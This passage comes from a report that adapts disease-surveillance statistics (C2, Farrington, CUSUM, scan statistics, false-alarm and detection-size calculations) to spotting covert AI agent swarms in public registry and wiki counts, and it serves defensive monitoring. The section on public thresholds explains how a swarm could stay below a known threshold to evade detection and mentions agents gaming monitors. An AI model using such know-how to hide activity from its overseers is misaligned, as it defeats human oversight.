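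Past weeks far above the curve are probably old outbreaks, so the method gives them less weight and fits the curve again. It then extends the curve to the current week and calculates an upper limit, U, that an ordinary week would exceed only with a small probability set in advance. If the count is above U, the method raises an alarm. In an example from Allévius and Höhle, the upper limit for meningococcal disease in Germany in January 2008 was 21.1 cases. The actual count was 13, so the method raised no alarm.

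Angela Noufaily and colleagues later improved the method by using all past weeks instead of only the matching ones. Their version accounts for seasons by dividing the year into ten periods, each with its own level. It also leaves out the latest 26 weeks, for the same reason that C2 leaves out two days. In *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle show that it gave fewer alarms than the original on German salmonella counts and still detected a known outbreak.

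The improved version computes an exceedance score, (y − μ) / (U − μ), where y is the current week's count, μ is the expected count and U is the upper limit. A score of 1 or more is an alarm. If a registry's expected count is 200 uploads, its upper limit is 260 and its actual count is 290, the score is 90 / 60 = 1.5. Since the score has no units, a watcher with alarms on several series can use it to decide which to look at first.

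Growth is a particular problem online. The original method drops the trend if the forecast would be higher than every past count, which is a sensible precaution for diseases. But on a registry that grows every year, it would drop the trend constantly, so the expected count would be too low and there would be an alarm almost every week. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that keeps the trend except when data are very sparse. A public watch should use that version, although a swarm that had been growing for more than half a year would have become part of the trend.

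Later methods account for more of the known influences on counts. Public Health England's daily system, RAMMIE, includes the day of the week, the month and public holidays. When Noufaily and colleagues compared it with the improved Farrington method on simulated data, RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier, but Farrington was better at separating outbreak days from ordinary ones. A method called boda can include other influences. When tested on infections with the gut bacterium *Campylobacter*, it accounted for humidity and for a period in 2011 when doctors were testing more patients because of a different outbreak. For a registry, the equivalent would be a conference deadline or a change to the sign-up rules.

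Germany's national public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, uses the improved Farrington method and still gets many false alarms. *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019) proposes training a classifier on past weeks that epidemiologists have labelled as outbreak or normal. Germany has plenty of labelled outbreaks, but only a handful of agent swarms are publicly known, which is not yet enough to train a classifier.

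### Scan statistics: looking for clusters

A rise on a few small sites can go unnoticed in a total for hundreds of sites. The scan statistic, developed for disease mainly by Martin Kulldorff, searches for the group of places and recent days whose excess is least likely to be due to chance. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, describe a version that needs only the counts, not the population of each area. That suits the web, where nobody knows how many people might have edited a given wiki.

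New York City's health department used it on emergency visits. Every day the software drew thousands of overlapping circles on the map, up to 5 kilometres in radius, and combined each with the last one to seven days. The expected count in each of these windows is

e = (cases in those places over the whole period) × (cases on those days in all places) / N

where N is the number of cases everywhere over the whole period, here 30 days. If c is the number of cases actually in the window, its score is

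c·ln(c/e) + (N − c)·ln((N − c)/(N − e))

Only windows with c above e count, and the one with the highest score is the candidate outbreak.

In an invented example, 40 small wikis received a total of 6,000 edits in 30 days, of which 300, or 5 per cent, were to five chemistry wikis. Over the last two days, the 40 wikis received 400 edits, exactly the average for two days, so a rule based on the total would not raise an alarm. The expected number for the chemistry wikis was 5 per cent of those edits, or 20, but they received 45. The score is 45·ln(45/20) + 5,955·ln(5,955/5,980), or about 11.5.

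Whether a score of 11.5 is unusual depends on how many windows the software tried, because the best of several thousand will be high by chance alone. To allow for this, the software shuffles the dates among the edits, keeping the total for each wiki and each day the same, and finds the best score again, typically 999 times. If the real score is higher than all 999, a score that high would occur by chance about once in a thousand daily scans, or once in 2.7 years.

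"Place" needs a new meaning online, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Platform.** Each registry or wiki is one place. The counts already exist, but a map of which platforms are neighbours does not.
- **Network range.** A place is a block of internet addresses or one hosting company. Some small wikis show the address of anyone who edits without an account, but registries generally keep addresses private.
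- **Topic.** A place is a subject, such as chemistry pages or packages with similar names.

Grouping counts by topic is probably the most promising approach, because agents working on related tasks tend to look for related things. It also requires the most preparation, since the watcher has to sort pages and packages into topics before seeing the counts. Otherwise, the watcher could call almost any odd collection of edits a topic afterwards.

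Clusters don't have to be circles, which make no sense for topics. Costa and Kulldorff (2014), in *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, build clusters along a graph, a set of points joined by links. A watcher could link two wikis that share a language or a subject. Some restriction like this is necessary because 40 wikis can form about a trillion different groups. Allévius and Höhle describe another approach, which is to rank the places by how unusual they look and then test only the top one, the top two and so on. That leaves 40 groups to test and needs no map.

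Kulldorff's method compares places with each other, so if edits doubled on every wiki at once, each would keep its usual share and the scan would find nothing. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, found that the method detected small outbreaks well where daily counts were high but performed extremely poorly when an outbreak affected much of the area. Another version avoids this problem by calculating expected counts from past data. A watcher who prefers Kulldorff's version should also run C2 or a CUSUM on the total.

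Missing data can create clusters too. In New York's first trials, hospital records that had not arrived caused several highly significant signals. A crawler that failed to reach half its wikis for a day would create clusters in the same way.

### Which method suits which series

For package uploads and new accounts on large sites, the weekly cycle is the main obstacle. Programmers upload less at weekends, so plain C2 would tend to alarm on Mondays and miss rises on Sundays. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) tested several changes in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*. They compared weekdays only with other weekdays and weekend days only with other weekend days, lengthened the baseline to 28 days, adjusted for the total number of visits, and set a minimum SD of 1. On data from US military clinics, which are nearly empty at weekends, these changes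 together raised the share of artificial increases detected from 40.6 to 82.0 per cent without more alarms. In hospital emergency rooms, which are about as busy on Sundays as on Tuesdays, separating the weekends made detection slightly worse. New York City's version of C2, described in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, therefore omits that step.

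So a watcher should first plot a series by day of the week, and separate weekends from weekdays only if they differ. On a registry, the equivalent of adjusting for total visits is comparing uploads from brand-new accounts with all uploads that day.

Quiet wikis have the opposite problem, because their counts are close to zero. After a week without edits the SD is zero and C2 cannot be calculated. A week with one or two edits a day is hardly better. Allévius and Höhle show that with such a baseline the three-SD rule gives a false alarm on 9.5 per cent of days. A CUSUM designed for small counts works better. It adds up the raw counts, S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + y(t) − k), with

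k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

where λ₀ is the normal daily average and λ₁ is the average worth detecting. For a wiki with one edit a day where three would be suspicious, k is 2 / ln 3, or 1.82. Three edits a day would then raise the total by 1.18 each day. A watcher following thousands of such wikis should add a scan statistic, since a swarm may leave only a few edits on each.

A surge like the one on RubyGems in May would probably set off any of these rules, and a single-day rule is the simplest. Detecting another swarm in the following week is harder. A burst enters C2's baseline three days later and stays there until the ninth day, raising the threshold so far that a second, smaller swarm could go undetected. Salmon and colleagues show this happening to C1 after a German salmonella outbreak in 2011. The obvious fix is to leave days that have already caused an alarm out of the baseline.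 The single-day rule is quicker to detect bursts, and the CUSUM is quicker to detect small lasting rises. Bourazas and a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, both note that people often run the two together for this reason, and a public watch should do the same.

Some series jump to a new level for reasons unrelated to agents, as Cloudflare's bot share apparently did in September when the company changed its labels. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would then alarm every day until somebody reset it. C2 would alarm for about three days, until the new level began to enter its baseline, and would adjust fully within ten days, so it suits traffic shares better. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a similar choice in Brazil, where the system's designers used C1 and C2 with baselines of 8 and 12 weeks after the COVID-19 pandemic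 had disrupted their older data.

Farrington's method needs several years of fairly stable history, which few public web series have. The best candidates are Wikipedia's edits and GitHub's public actions, and the archive of GitHub actions goes back to 2011. Counts of new certificates are a poor candidate because certificate lifetimes became shorter in March 2026, which makes earlier years a misleading baseline.

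## How many false alarms would a watcher have to accept?

At its usual threshold, the C2 rule gives about one false alarm every 65 days on a single series. Someone who follows one registry could tolerate that. But nobody knows where the next swarm will appear, so a public watch would have to follow thousands of series. On 10,000 series, C2 would give about 155 false alarms a day.

Raising the threshold reduces that number, but the watcher then misses more swarms or finds them later. *Statistical issues in syndromic surveillance systems* (Stoto, 2002) measured this trade-off on daily counts of flu-like illness from a hospital emergency department. Stoto added 18 invented cases over three days and ran four detection algorithms. Outside the flu season, each had roughly a 50 per cent chance of detecting the outbreak on the second day and nearly 100 per cent on the third. During the flu season,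 the threshold had to be higher to keep flu itself from setting off the alarm, and the chance on the third day was only 3 to 19 per cent. When Stoto spread the same 18 cases over nine days, even the best algorithms needed all nine days to reach a 50 per cent chance of detection outside the flu season.

The trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms applies to a fixed method and fixed data. A new data source or a better algorithm can raise sensitivity without adding false alarms, according to *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, guidance that Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues wrote for the CDC.

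### Why most alarms would be false

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(swarm | alarm) = P(alarm | swarm)·P(swarm) / [P(alarm | swarm)·P(swarm) + P(alarm | no swarm)·P(no swarm)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the positive predictive value (PPV), P(alarm | swarm) is the sensitivity, and P(swarm) is the base rate, the share of all tests that have a swarm behind them. Multiplying the top and bottom by the number of tests in a year gives a simpler form:

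PPV = s·n / (s·n + f·T)

Here s is the sensitivity, n is the number of real swarms a year, f is the chance of a false alarm on one test, and T is the number of tests a year. Testing 10,000 series daily gives a T of 3.65 million. Suppose n is 10 and each swarm is visible in one series.

| | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False alarms a year | 3,650 | 3.65 |
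| Swarms that raise an alarm | 8 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 8 / 3,658 = 0.2% | 5 / 8.65 = 58% |

Better sensitivity would hardly raise the PPV at the looser threshold. Even if all ten swarms triggered an alarm, the PPV would still be under 0.3 per cent, because false alarms would far outnumber the true ones.

The same problem arose long ago in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability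 to recognise intrusions. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Public health departments tolerate far higher false alarm rates per series because each department follows few series. Siegrist and Pavlin's *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation* tested algorithms at one false alarm per city every two, four or six weeks. Even at one every six weeks per series, 10,000 series would produce nearly 240 false alarms a day.

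The base rate for swarms could rise, which Axelsson did not expect for intrusions. If covert swarms became ten times as common as the assumed ten a year, which is itself a guess, the PPV would rise from 0.2 to about 2 per cent at the looser threshold and from 58 to 93 per cent at the stricter one.

### What a strict threshold costs in delay

If daily counts follow a normal distribution and the watcher knows the true mean and SD, a threshold 3.1 SDs above the mean gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000,000 requires a threshold of 4.75 SDs. A swarm that adds 3.9 SDs to each day's count has an 80 per cent chance of passing the lower threshold on any one day, but only a 21 per cent chance of passing the higher one, so the average wait for an alarm rises from just over a day to about five days.

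The 50 per cent sensitivity in the table is too high if swarms are one-day bursts of that size. At a sensitivity of 21 per cent, about two swarms a year would raise an alarm and the PPV would be 36 per cent.

A higher threshold delays detection less when the swarm is growing. A swarm that doubles every three days would take less than two days to grow from the lower threshold to the higher one. The delay is longest for a swarm that stays small. A steady rise of one SD would take an average of 31 years to set off a single-day rule at 4.75 SDs.

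A CUSUM does much better. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a lower limit on the average delay of any detector when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

γ is the average run length when nothing is happening, and I measures how much the counts change. For a rise of μ SDs, I is μ²/2. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore adds ln(1,000)/I to the delay, which is about 14 days for a rise of one SD and a day and a half for a rise of three. A CUSUM that finds a one-SD rise in ten days with one false alarm every 1,000 days would need about 24 days with one every million.

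These figures also assume that the baseline is known accurately. With only seven days of history, as in C2, a false-alarm chance of one in a million would require a threshold of about 19 SDs, so the rule would catch only enormous surges. With 28 days, the threshold falls to about six SDs. It would also be hard to check that the real rate was one in a million, since a single series would take about 2,700 years to produce one such false alarm.

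### Ways to get fewer false alarms

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for running many tests, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of series. A watcher who accepts a 1 per cent chance of at least one false alarm per day across 10,000 series must allow each series only a one in a million chance, which is the strict threshold described earlier. *Advances in spatiotemporal models for non-communicable disease surveillance* calls the results of this correction conservative, which here means that the watcher would miss more swarms.

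Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of flagged series that are false. The watcher first gives each series a p-value, the chance that an ordinary day would produce a count at least as high. The next step is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ i·q / m

where q is the acceptable false discovery rate and m is the number of series. The watcher then flags that series and all those with smaller p-values. With q at 1 per cent and 10,000 series, one series on its own still needs a p-value of one in a million. But if 100 series rise on the same day, each needs only one in 10,000. The method suits a swarm that leaves a few edits on each of many wikis, and gives no extra help with a swarm on a single registry.

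It is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because most days have no swarm, and on those days every flagged series is false. With q at 20 per cent, a watcher would get a false alarm on about one ordinary day in five, or some 70 days a year. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this problem is general. Any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes, so someone who waits for the first alarm and reports it can have a false discovery rate of 100 per cent.

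Their substitute, "error over patience", divides the error by the expected time spent watching. To keep the false discovery rate below 20 per cent over a year of watching, a watcher would have to limit this ratio to 0.2/365 per day, which implies a mean of at least five years to the first false alarm across all the series together. Some other methods keep the false discovery rate down indefinitely by raising their thresholds over time, but Halme and Koivunen warn that this can make them very slow to detect a change that comes late.

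Suppose the watcher groups the 10,000 series into 5,000 pairs and raises an alarm only when both members of a pair pass the 1-in-1,000 threshold on the same day. If the two are independent, the chance of a false alarm is one in a million per pair per day, or about 1.8 false alarms a year. If every swarm shows up in both series of a pair, with an 80 per cent chance of detection in each, the watcher detects an average of 6.4 of the ten swarms. The PPV is then 78 per cent, and sensitivity is higher than with the strict threshold.

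Both conditions are hard to meet. A swarm that uses only one registry would never raise an alarm. Series from the web also often move together, and *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance* points out that monitoring several series in parallel tends to ignore this. If just one in ten false alarms in one series coincided with a false alarm in its partner, there would be about 180 false alarms a year and the PPV would fall to 3 per cent.

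Combining sources did work well for COVID-19. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) tested its methods on 367 outbreaks in 97 American counties. The best single source, Google searches for "How long does covid last?", gave early warning of 237 outbreaks and raised 374 false alarms. A method combining many sources gave early warning of 254 outbreaks and raised only 110 false alarms, though its warnings tended to come later. But those counties averaged nearly five outbreaks each in two years, so the base rate was far more favourable than it would be for swarms.

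A watcher with only one series can require it to stay high for several days in a row before raising an alarm, as *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* does. Each extra day delays the alarm by a day and could cause the watcher to miss a short burst.

**Taking a quick second look.** At the looser threshold, the watcher gets about ten alarms a day. Spending five minutes on each to open a few of the new packages or edits behind it would take 50 minutes a day. Suppose this check dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones. About 37 false alarms and seven real ones would then go on to a full investigation each year. The PPV would be only 16 per cent, but the watcher would find seven swarms instead of the five found at the strict threshold.

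Health departments already use alarms this way. Those using the American system ESSENCE have limited staff, so they use alarms to choose which data to examine more closely, and successful users do not base a response on an alarm alone, according to *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*. This is probably the best of the three remedies for someone watching public data, but it works only where outsiders can read the items behind a count. They can do that on registries and wikis, but not with Cloudflare's bot share.

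### Surges that no threshold removes

All the false alarms calculated so far come from chance. A product launch, a news event or an ordinary spam campaign also raises counts, often by far more than five SDs. These increases are real changes in the series, so neither a stricter threshold nor a correction for multiple testing will get rid of the false alarms they cause.

Disease surveillance has the same difficulty. Balter, Weiss and colleagues found in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* that 73 of 98 citywide signals for gastrointestinal illness came during seasonal rises.

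If just one series in a hundred had one irrelevant surge a year, the watcher would get 100 more alarms, and the PPV calculated for the strict threshold would fall from 58 per cent to below 5 per cent. Requiring agreement between series could make the problem worse, since a news event can raise several of them at once.

A watcher can rule out some false alarms by checking each alarm against a calendar of software releases, conferences and announced agent projects. Narrower counts can also reduce false alarms. In a later article, *Syndromic Surveillance*, Stoto suggests looking for fever together with rash, which is rare and points to smallpox, instead of common flu symptoms. On a registry, the equivalent might be counting uploads from accounts less than a day old. That would exclude most of the activity around a popular new tool, but it would still include spam and miss any swarm that used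 older accounts.

It is often unclear afterwards whether an alarm was false and, if so, which kind of false alarm it was. Burkom, Coberly and colleagues (2014) prefer the term "background alarm" because false positives are hard to verify in real surveillance data and many alerts are never investigated.

### Setting the threshold by cost

An alarm is worth investigating if

PPV × L > C

where C is the cost of the investigation and L is the loss that finding the swarm would prevent. If an investigation takes a day's work costing $500 and finding a swarm prevents $100,000 of harm, the alarm needs at least a 0.5 per cent chance of being real.

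The table below compares the yearly cost of investigations and missed swarms under three policies. It assumes the same ten swarms a year and leaves out irrelevant surges. All the prices are invented, including the $5 for a five-minute look.

| Policy | Full investigations | Swarms missed | Cost if L = $10,000 | Cost if L = $100,000 | Cost if L = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, investigate everything | 3,658 | 2 | $1.85 million | $2.03 million | $3.83 million |
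| Strict threshold | 9 | 5 | $54,000 | $504,000 | $5.0 million |
| Loose threshold, then a cheap look | 44 | 2.8 | $68,000 | $320,000 | $2.84 million |

The cheap look is the best policy when a missed swarm costs between about $16,000 and $2.2 million. The strict threshold is cheaper below that range, and above it the best policy is to investigate everything.

For a swarm that stays until somebody finds it, the loss depends on the delay. Let D be the loss per day from one undetected swarm. With a CUSUM on every series, the yearly cost is approximately

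C·T/γ + n·D·ln(γ)/I

The left-hand term is the cost of false alarms and the right-hand term is the cost of delay. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the cheapest average run length:

γ = C·T·I / (n·D)

If C is $500, D is $1,000 a day and the rise to detect is one SD, γ is 91,250 days per series. That means 40 false alarms a year across the 10,000 series, costing $20,000. If all ten swarms last long enough to raise an alarm, one alarm in five is real. Doubling the daily loss would justify twice as many false alarms.

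L and D are the hardest numbers to estimate because they should include only harm that the alarm would prevent. An exceptionally large outbreak is obvious without a sophisticated system, and Stoto warns that the smallest outbreak a system can detect may be only slightly smaller than one that is obvious anyway. In 2005 this was a serious argument against spending heavily on syndromic surveillance, which nobody had yet shown to be useful for early detection. The argument applies only partly to agents, because the surge at RubyGems was obvious within a day but its cause was not.

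C should include more than the investigator's time, for instance the harm to ordinary users if a platform blocks them after a false alarm. Buehler and colleagues add the risk that staff worn down by false alarms will ignore a real one. They also note that the perceived threat and the available staff change over time, so the best threshold changes too. Irrelevant surges, unlike chance alarms, cost about the same at either threshold if the watcher investigates them all. A hundred a year would add $50,000, which barely affects where to set the threshold but could make the watch not worth running.

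## How large must a swarm be before the counts show it?

The smallest swarm that a count can reveal depends mainly on how much the count varies when nothing unusual is happening. The simplest case is a series of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the mean is L events a day, the SD is √L, so a swarm reaches a three-SD threshold in one day when it adds

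3√L events

Over T days the expected total is LT and its SD is √(LT). A swarm that adds e events a day adds eT in all, which reaches three SDs when eT = 3√(LT). Dividing by T gives

e = 3√(L/T) events a day

On a registry with 10,000 uploads a day, a one-day burst must add 300 uploads, or 3 per cent of the daily total, to show in the counts. A swarm that stays for 100 days needs to add only 30 a day, but by the end it has made 3,000 uploads, ten times as many as the burst.

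An excess of exactly three SDs passes the three-SD threshold only half the time, because ordinary variation is as likely to lower the count as to raise it. A burst must contain about 384 uploads to have an 80 per cent chance of triggering an alarm that day. Someone monitoring 10,000 series might need the strict threshold of 4.75 SDs to limit false alarms, and the burst would then have to contain about 559 uploads.

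At the other extreme is a wiki with 20 edits in ten years, or one every six months. The formula doesn't work for counts this small (it gives 0.22 of an edit), but the Poisson distribution shows that two edits would fall on the same day by chance about once in 180 years. Someone watching 10,000 such wikis would still see a same-day pair about once a week, and more often in practice, because people who correct one mistake tend to notice another. Counting different editors instead of edits removes most of those pairs. For comparison, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts by the agents that used the small German wiki.

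### From events to agents

To estimate the number of agents from a count of events, a watcher has to know how many visible events each agent causes. If each agent uploads two packages a day and half of them go to the registry being watched, 300 extra uploads a day there imply 300 agents. If each agent uploads one package there every ten days, the same increase implies 3,000 agents. Agents that only read pages add nothing to the upload count, however many there are.

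Health departments have the same problem, since most sick people never enter their data. In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) examined the problem in England, using examples that included cryptosporidiosis, a stomach illness that people catch from contaminated water. They estimated that 2.3 per cent of those who fall ill see a general practitioner during working hours, and that doctors record 75 per cent of those visits as diarrhoea. In one area they modelled, 95 per cent of practices reported their data. Multiplying the three shares gives about one case in 61 that entered the count.

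Colón-González and colleagues then added simulated outbreaks of increasing size to realistic baselines until the system detected at least half of them. The smallest detectable outbreaks had 700 to 1,300 people with symptoms, depending on the area, and detection took 18 or 19 days. The researchers doubted that such late alarms would be much use.

A public watch could run the same test by adding simulated swarms to its own stored counts and finding the size at which its rules detect half of them. The result would be more trustworthy than any formula, but it would still depend on a guess about how many visible events each agent produces.

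### Real counts vary more than Poisson counts

Sign-ups and uploads tend to come in clumps, which widens their spread. If the underlying rate itself varies from day to day by a fraction c of its mean, the SD becomes

√(L + c²L²)

The table shows the smallest visible one-day excess with and without a variation of 10 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Events per day | Poisson | With 10% extra variation | The latter as a share of the mean |
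|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 42 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3,015 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30% |

The extra variation hardly matters on a small site, but on a large one it accounts for nearly all the spread, so the smallest visible excess becomes a fixed share of the traffic. If one site is a hundred times busier than another and both are large, it can hide a swarm a hundred times larger, compared with only ten times larger under the Poisson formula.

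Variation well beyond the Poisson level is common in health data. *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* gives a median of 7 orders a week for tests related to abortion and reproduction in horses, with an SD of 9.6. A Poisson count of that size would have an SD of about 3. With the recommended method, which raised an alert about every 17 weeks, a one-week spike had to add 30 orders, over four times the weekly median, to be detected 93 per cent of the time. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, an evaluation of the Solomon Islands system, found that the chance of an alert fell as baseline variance rose. The system detected 11.8 per cent of simulated outbreaks that caused a small increase in cases and only 40.5 per cent of those that caused a very large one.

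Averaging over many days helps less than the Poisson formula suggests, because busy days tend to follow busy days even after a model accounts for weekends and holidays. If daily counts vary by 10 per cent and are independent, a swarm on the 10,000-upload registry would need about 300 extra uploads a day to be detectable over 100 days. If the correlation between successive days is 0.5, those 100 days carry as much information as 33 independent ones, and the swarm would need about 520 extra uploads a day. At a correlation of 0.9, they carry only as much as five, and the swarm would need about 1,300.

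### Activity spread over many sites

Suppose that 100 small registries each get an average of 100 uploads a day, with Poisson variation. A swarm that uses only one registry becomes detectable at 30 extra uploads a day. If it spreads its uploads evenly over all 100 and the watcher checks each registry separately, it becomes detectable only at 30 extra uploads on each, or 3,000 in total. If the watcher instead adds the counts together, the mean is 10,000 a day and the swarm becomes detectable at 300 extra uploads in total.

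For k equal sites, the detection threshold is 3√L for a swarm that stays at one site, 3k√L for one spread evenly across all k sites when each is checked separately, and 3√(kL) for the same spread when the counts are pooled. Pooling therefore lowers the threshold for a scattered swarm by a factor of √k, but it is still √k times higher than the threshold for a swarm at one site.

Even that gain assumes that the sites vary independently, and web series often move together. If the correlation between any two registries is 0.1, the pooled threshold rises from 300 to about 990. At that correlation, pooling any number of registries helps no more than pooling ten independent ones.

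Pooling too widely also hides swarms. If a swarm uses only ten of the 100 registries, the watcher can detect it at about 95 extra uploads by pooling those ten, but only at 300 by pooling all 100. The watcher doesn't know which ten to choose. Scan statistics address this by searching through possible groups.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sewage and other sources, faces a similar choice. In *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats*, Bradshaw explains that a sample from a larger population gives a steadier estimate, which helps methods that look for growth over time. But when few people are infected, a sample from many people can dilute the pathogen too much to detect, while a sample from a few might include an infected person by luck. In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic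 Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) compared nasal swabs with sewage on a budget of about $1 million a year. For a virus with shedding like that of the COVID-19 virus, swabs were about twice as sensitive, and their advantage was larger in the luckiest simulation runs.

Bradshaw's compromise is to take many small samples and combine the data afterwards. This is often expensive with sewage, but it costs almost nothing with public web counts because each site already publishes its own series. A watcher should keep the series separate and test both individual sites and several pools of sites, though the extra tests will produce more false alarms. Each pool should keep the same sites throughout, or a newly added site will look like a rise.

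### A baseline that rises with lawful use

Averaging over a long period works only if the watcher knows what the count would have been without the swarm. That baseline is hard to know when lawful agent use is growing quickly.

Suppose lawful agents make 1,000 of the registry's 10,000 daily uploads, and their uploads grow by 41.5 per cent in a quarter, the rate that DataDome measured for AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. If the watcher expected 30 per cent, the forecast would be 115 uploads a day too low by the end of the quarter. A swarm adding 30 uploads a day should be visible over 100 days under the Poisson formula, but the forecast error is almost four times as large.

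The watcher can use a shorter period, which limits the error in the trend but leaves more random variation. If the forecast falls behind by d uploads a day for each day that passes, the smallest excess that stands clear of both is roughly

3√(L/T) + dT/2

Here d is about 1.3, and the best period is 38 days. The smallest visible excess over that period is about 73 uploads a day, well over twice the original figure, and it rises over longer periods.

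Comparing a narrower count, such as uploads from new accounts, with the registry's total corrects for this growth only if lawful agents raise both in the same proportion. If lawful agents open new accounts more often than people do, uploads from new accounts will rise faster than the total even without a covert swarm.

Disease researchers can sometimes avoid the problem because laboratories identify variants from their genes. *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) compares the growth of two labelled variants, so a general increase in testing largely cancels out. In all five major transitions between COVID-19 variants, a sustained difference in growth appeared 43 to 65 days before the new variant became dominant. However, dominance comes late in a variant's spread, and the method needs labels. A watcher could compare uploads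 by declared agents with all other uploads, but that second group would still mix uploads from people, undeclared lawful agents and any swarm.

Bradshaw notes that harmless organisms sometimes multiply too, and that they cause the most false alarms when their growth rate is close to a real threat's. Lawful traffic grows 41.5 per cent a quarter, so it doubles in about six months. A replicator that doubled in days would soon outpace it, so a rising baseline mainly hides swarms that grow slowly or not at all.

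### Thresholds that people know

These calculations assume that a swarm's activity doesn't depend on the threshold. Once a threshold is public, an operator who wants to stay unnoticed can keep the swarm's activity below it. The published metric then becomes much less useful for detecting swarms, and a series that stays below the threshold is weaker evidence that no swarm is present.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlled markets in which AI agents would trade with one another, and recommends withholding the details of monitoring from the agents so that they cannot game it. A public watch can follow this advice only in part, because anyone can read the underlying counts and outsiders need to know something about the method before they will trust an alarm. The watch could publish its general method and past results while keeping its current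 thresholds and choice of series private.

A known threshold still limits an operator who stays below it, though how much depends on the series. It allows almost no activity on a quiet wiki, but could allow thousands of uploads a day on a large registry with 10 per cent variation. Publishing the threshold should matter much less for agents that stray during a task.

*A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* suggests a way to find out whether a system still works.

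Under the 2021 proposal for the NAO, inspectors would release known amounts of foreign DNA or RNA without telling the people who collect the samples. A watch for AI swarms could do the same with harmless, marked uploads if the platform agreed.

### What better detection gains against a growing swarm

A population that starts with one copy and doubles every d days reaches N copies after d·log₂(N) days. If a better detector can raise the alarm at N/f copies instead of N, the alarm comes earlier by

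d·log₂(N) − d·log₂(N/f) = d·log₂(f) days

Doubling the sensitivity therefore gains one doubling time. A tenfold improvement gains 3.3 doubling times, and a hundredfold improvement gains 6.6.

*Simulating detection of COVID-19 with wastewater MGS* (Rice, 2025) models a system costing $10 million a year that sampled American sewage every day in early 2020, when infections were doubling every 3.9 days. MGS, or metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. The simulated system detected the virus between 20 and 23 February. With ten times the sensitivity, it did so between 8 and 10 February. The formula predicts detection 12.9 days earlier, and the simulated gains were 12 or 13 days.

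The more sensitive system's advantage looks much larger when measured in infections than in days. In a typical run, about 1,900 Americans had caught the virus when that system detected it, compared with about 16,000 for the ordinary system. For someone who has to remove every copy of a replicator, this reduction may matter more than the days gained.

The English simulations show the same pattern. Raising the share of emergency departments that reported data from 7 to 100 per cent, a 14-fold increase, cut the number of people ill with pandemic flu at detection from about 111,000 to 7,800. For a medium-sized pandemic, detection came only 31 days earlier, on day 56 instead of day 87. These simulated gains are probably optimistic, because Colón-González and colleagues raised the average count without raising its variance.

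More data usually brings more noise, so sensitivity grows more slowly than the data. Rice's system was an exception because it looked for a virus with no normal background and needed only five fragments to detect it, so ten times the signal made it ten times as sensitive. Upload counts do have a background. If a swarm is spread over many similar sites, following ten times as many of them multiplies its visible activity by ten and Poisson noise by √10. Sensitivity then improves about 3.2-fold, which means a growing swarm is detected only about 1.7 doubling times earlier. *Model-based assessment of sampling protocols for infectious disease genomic surveillance* (2023) likewise found that the benefit of sequencing more samples declined quickly.

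By contrast, cutting a day from processing always brings the alarm forward by a day. Rice (2024) shows in *NAO Cost Estimate MVP* that a delay of t days multiplies the number of infections at detection by e^(rt), where r is the growth rate. For a swarm that doubles every three days, Rice's formula for the time between samples implies that checking weekly instead of daily would mean an average of about 2.2 times as many copies when the alarm goes off. A watcher who checks weekly should probably automate daily checks before looking for more data.

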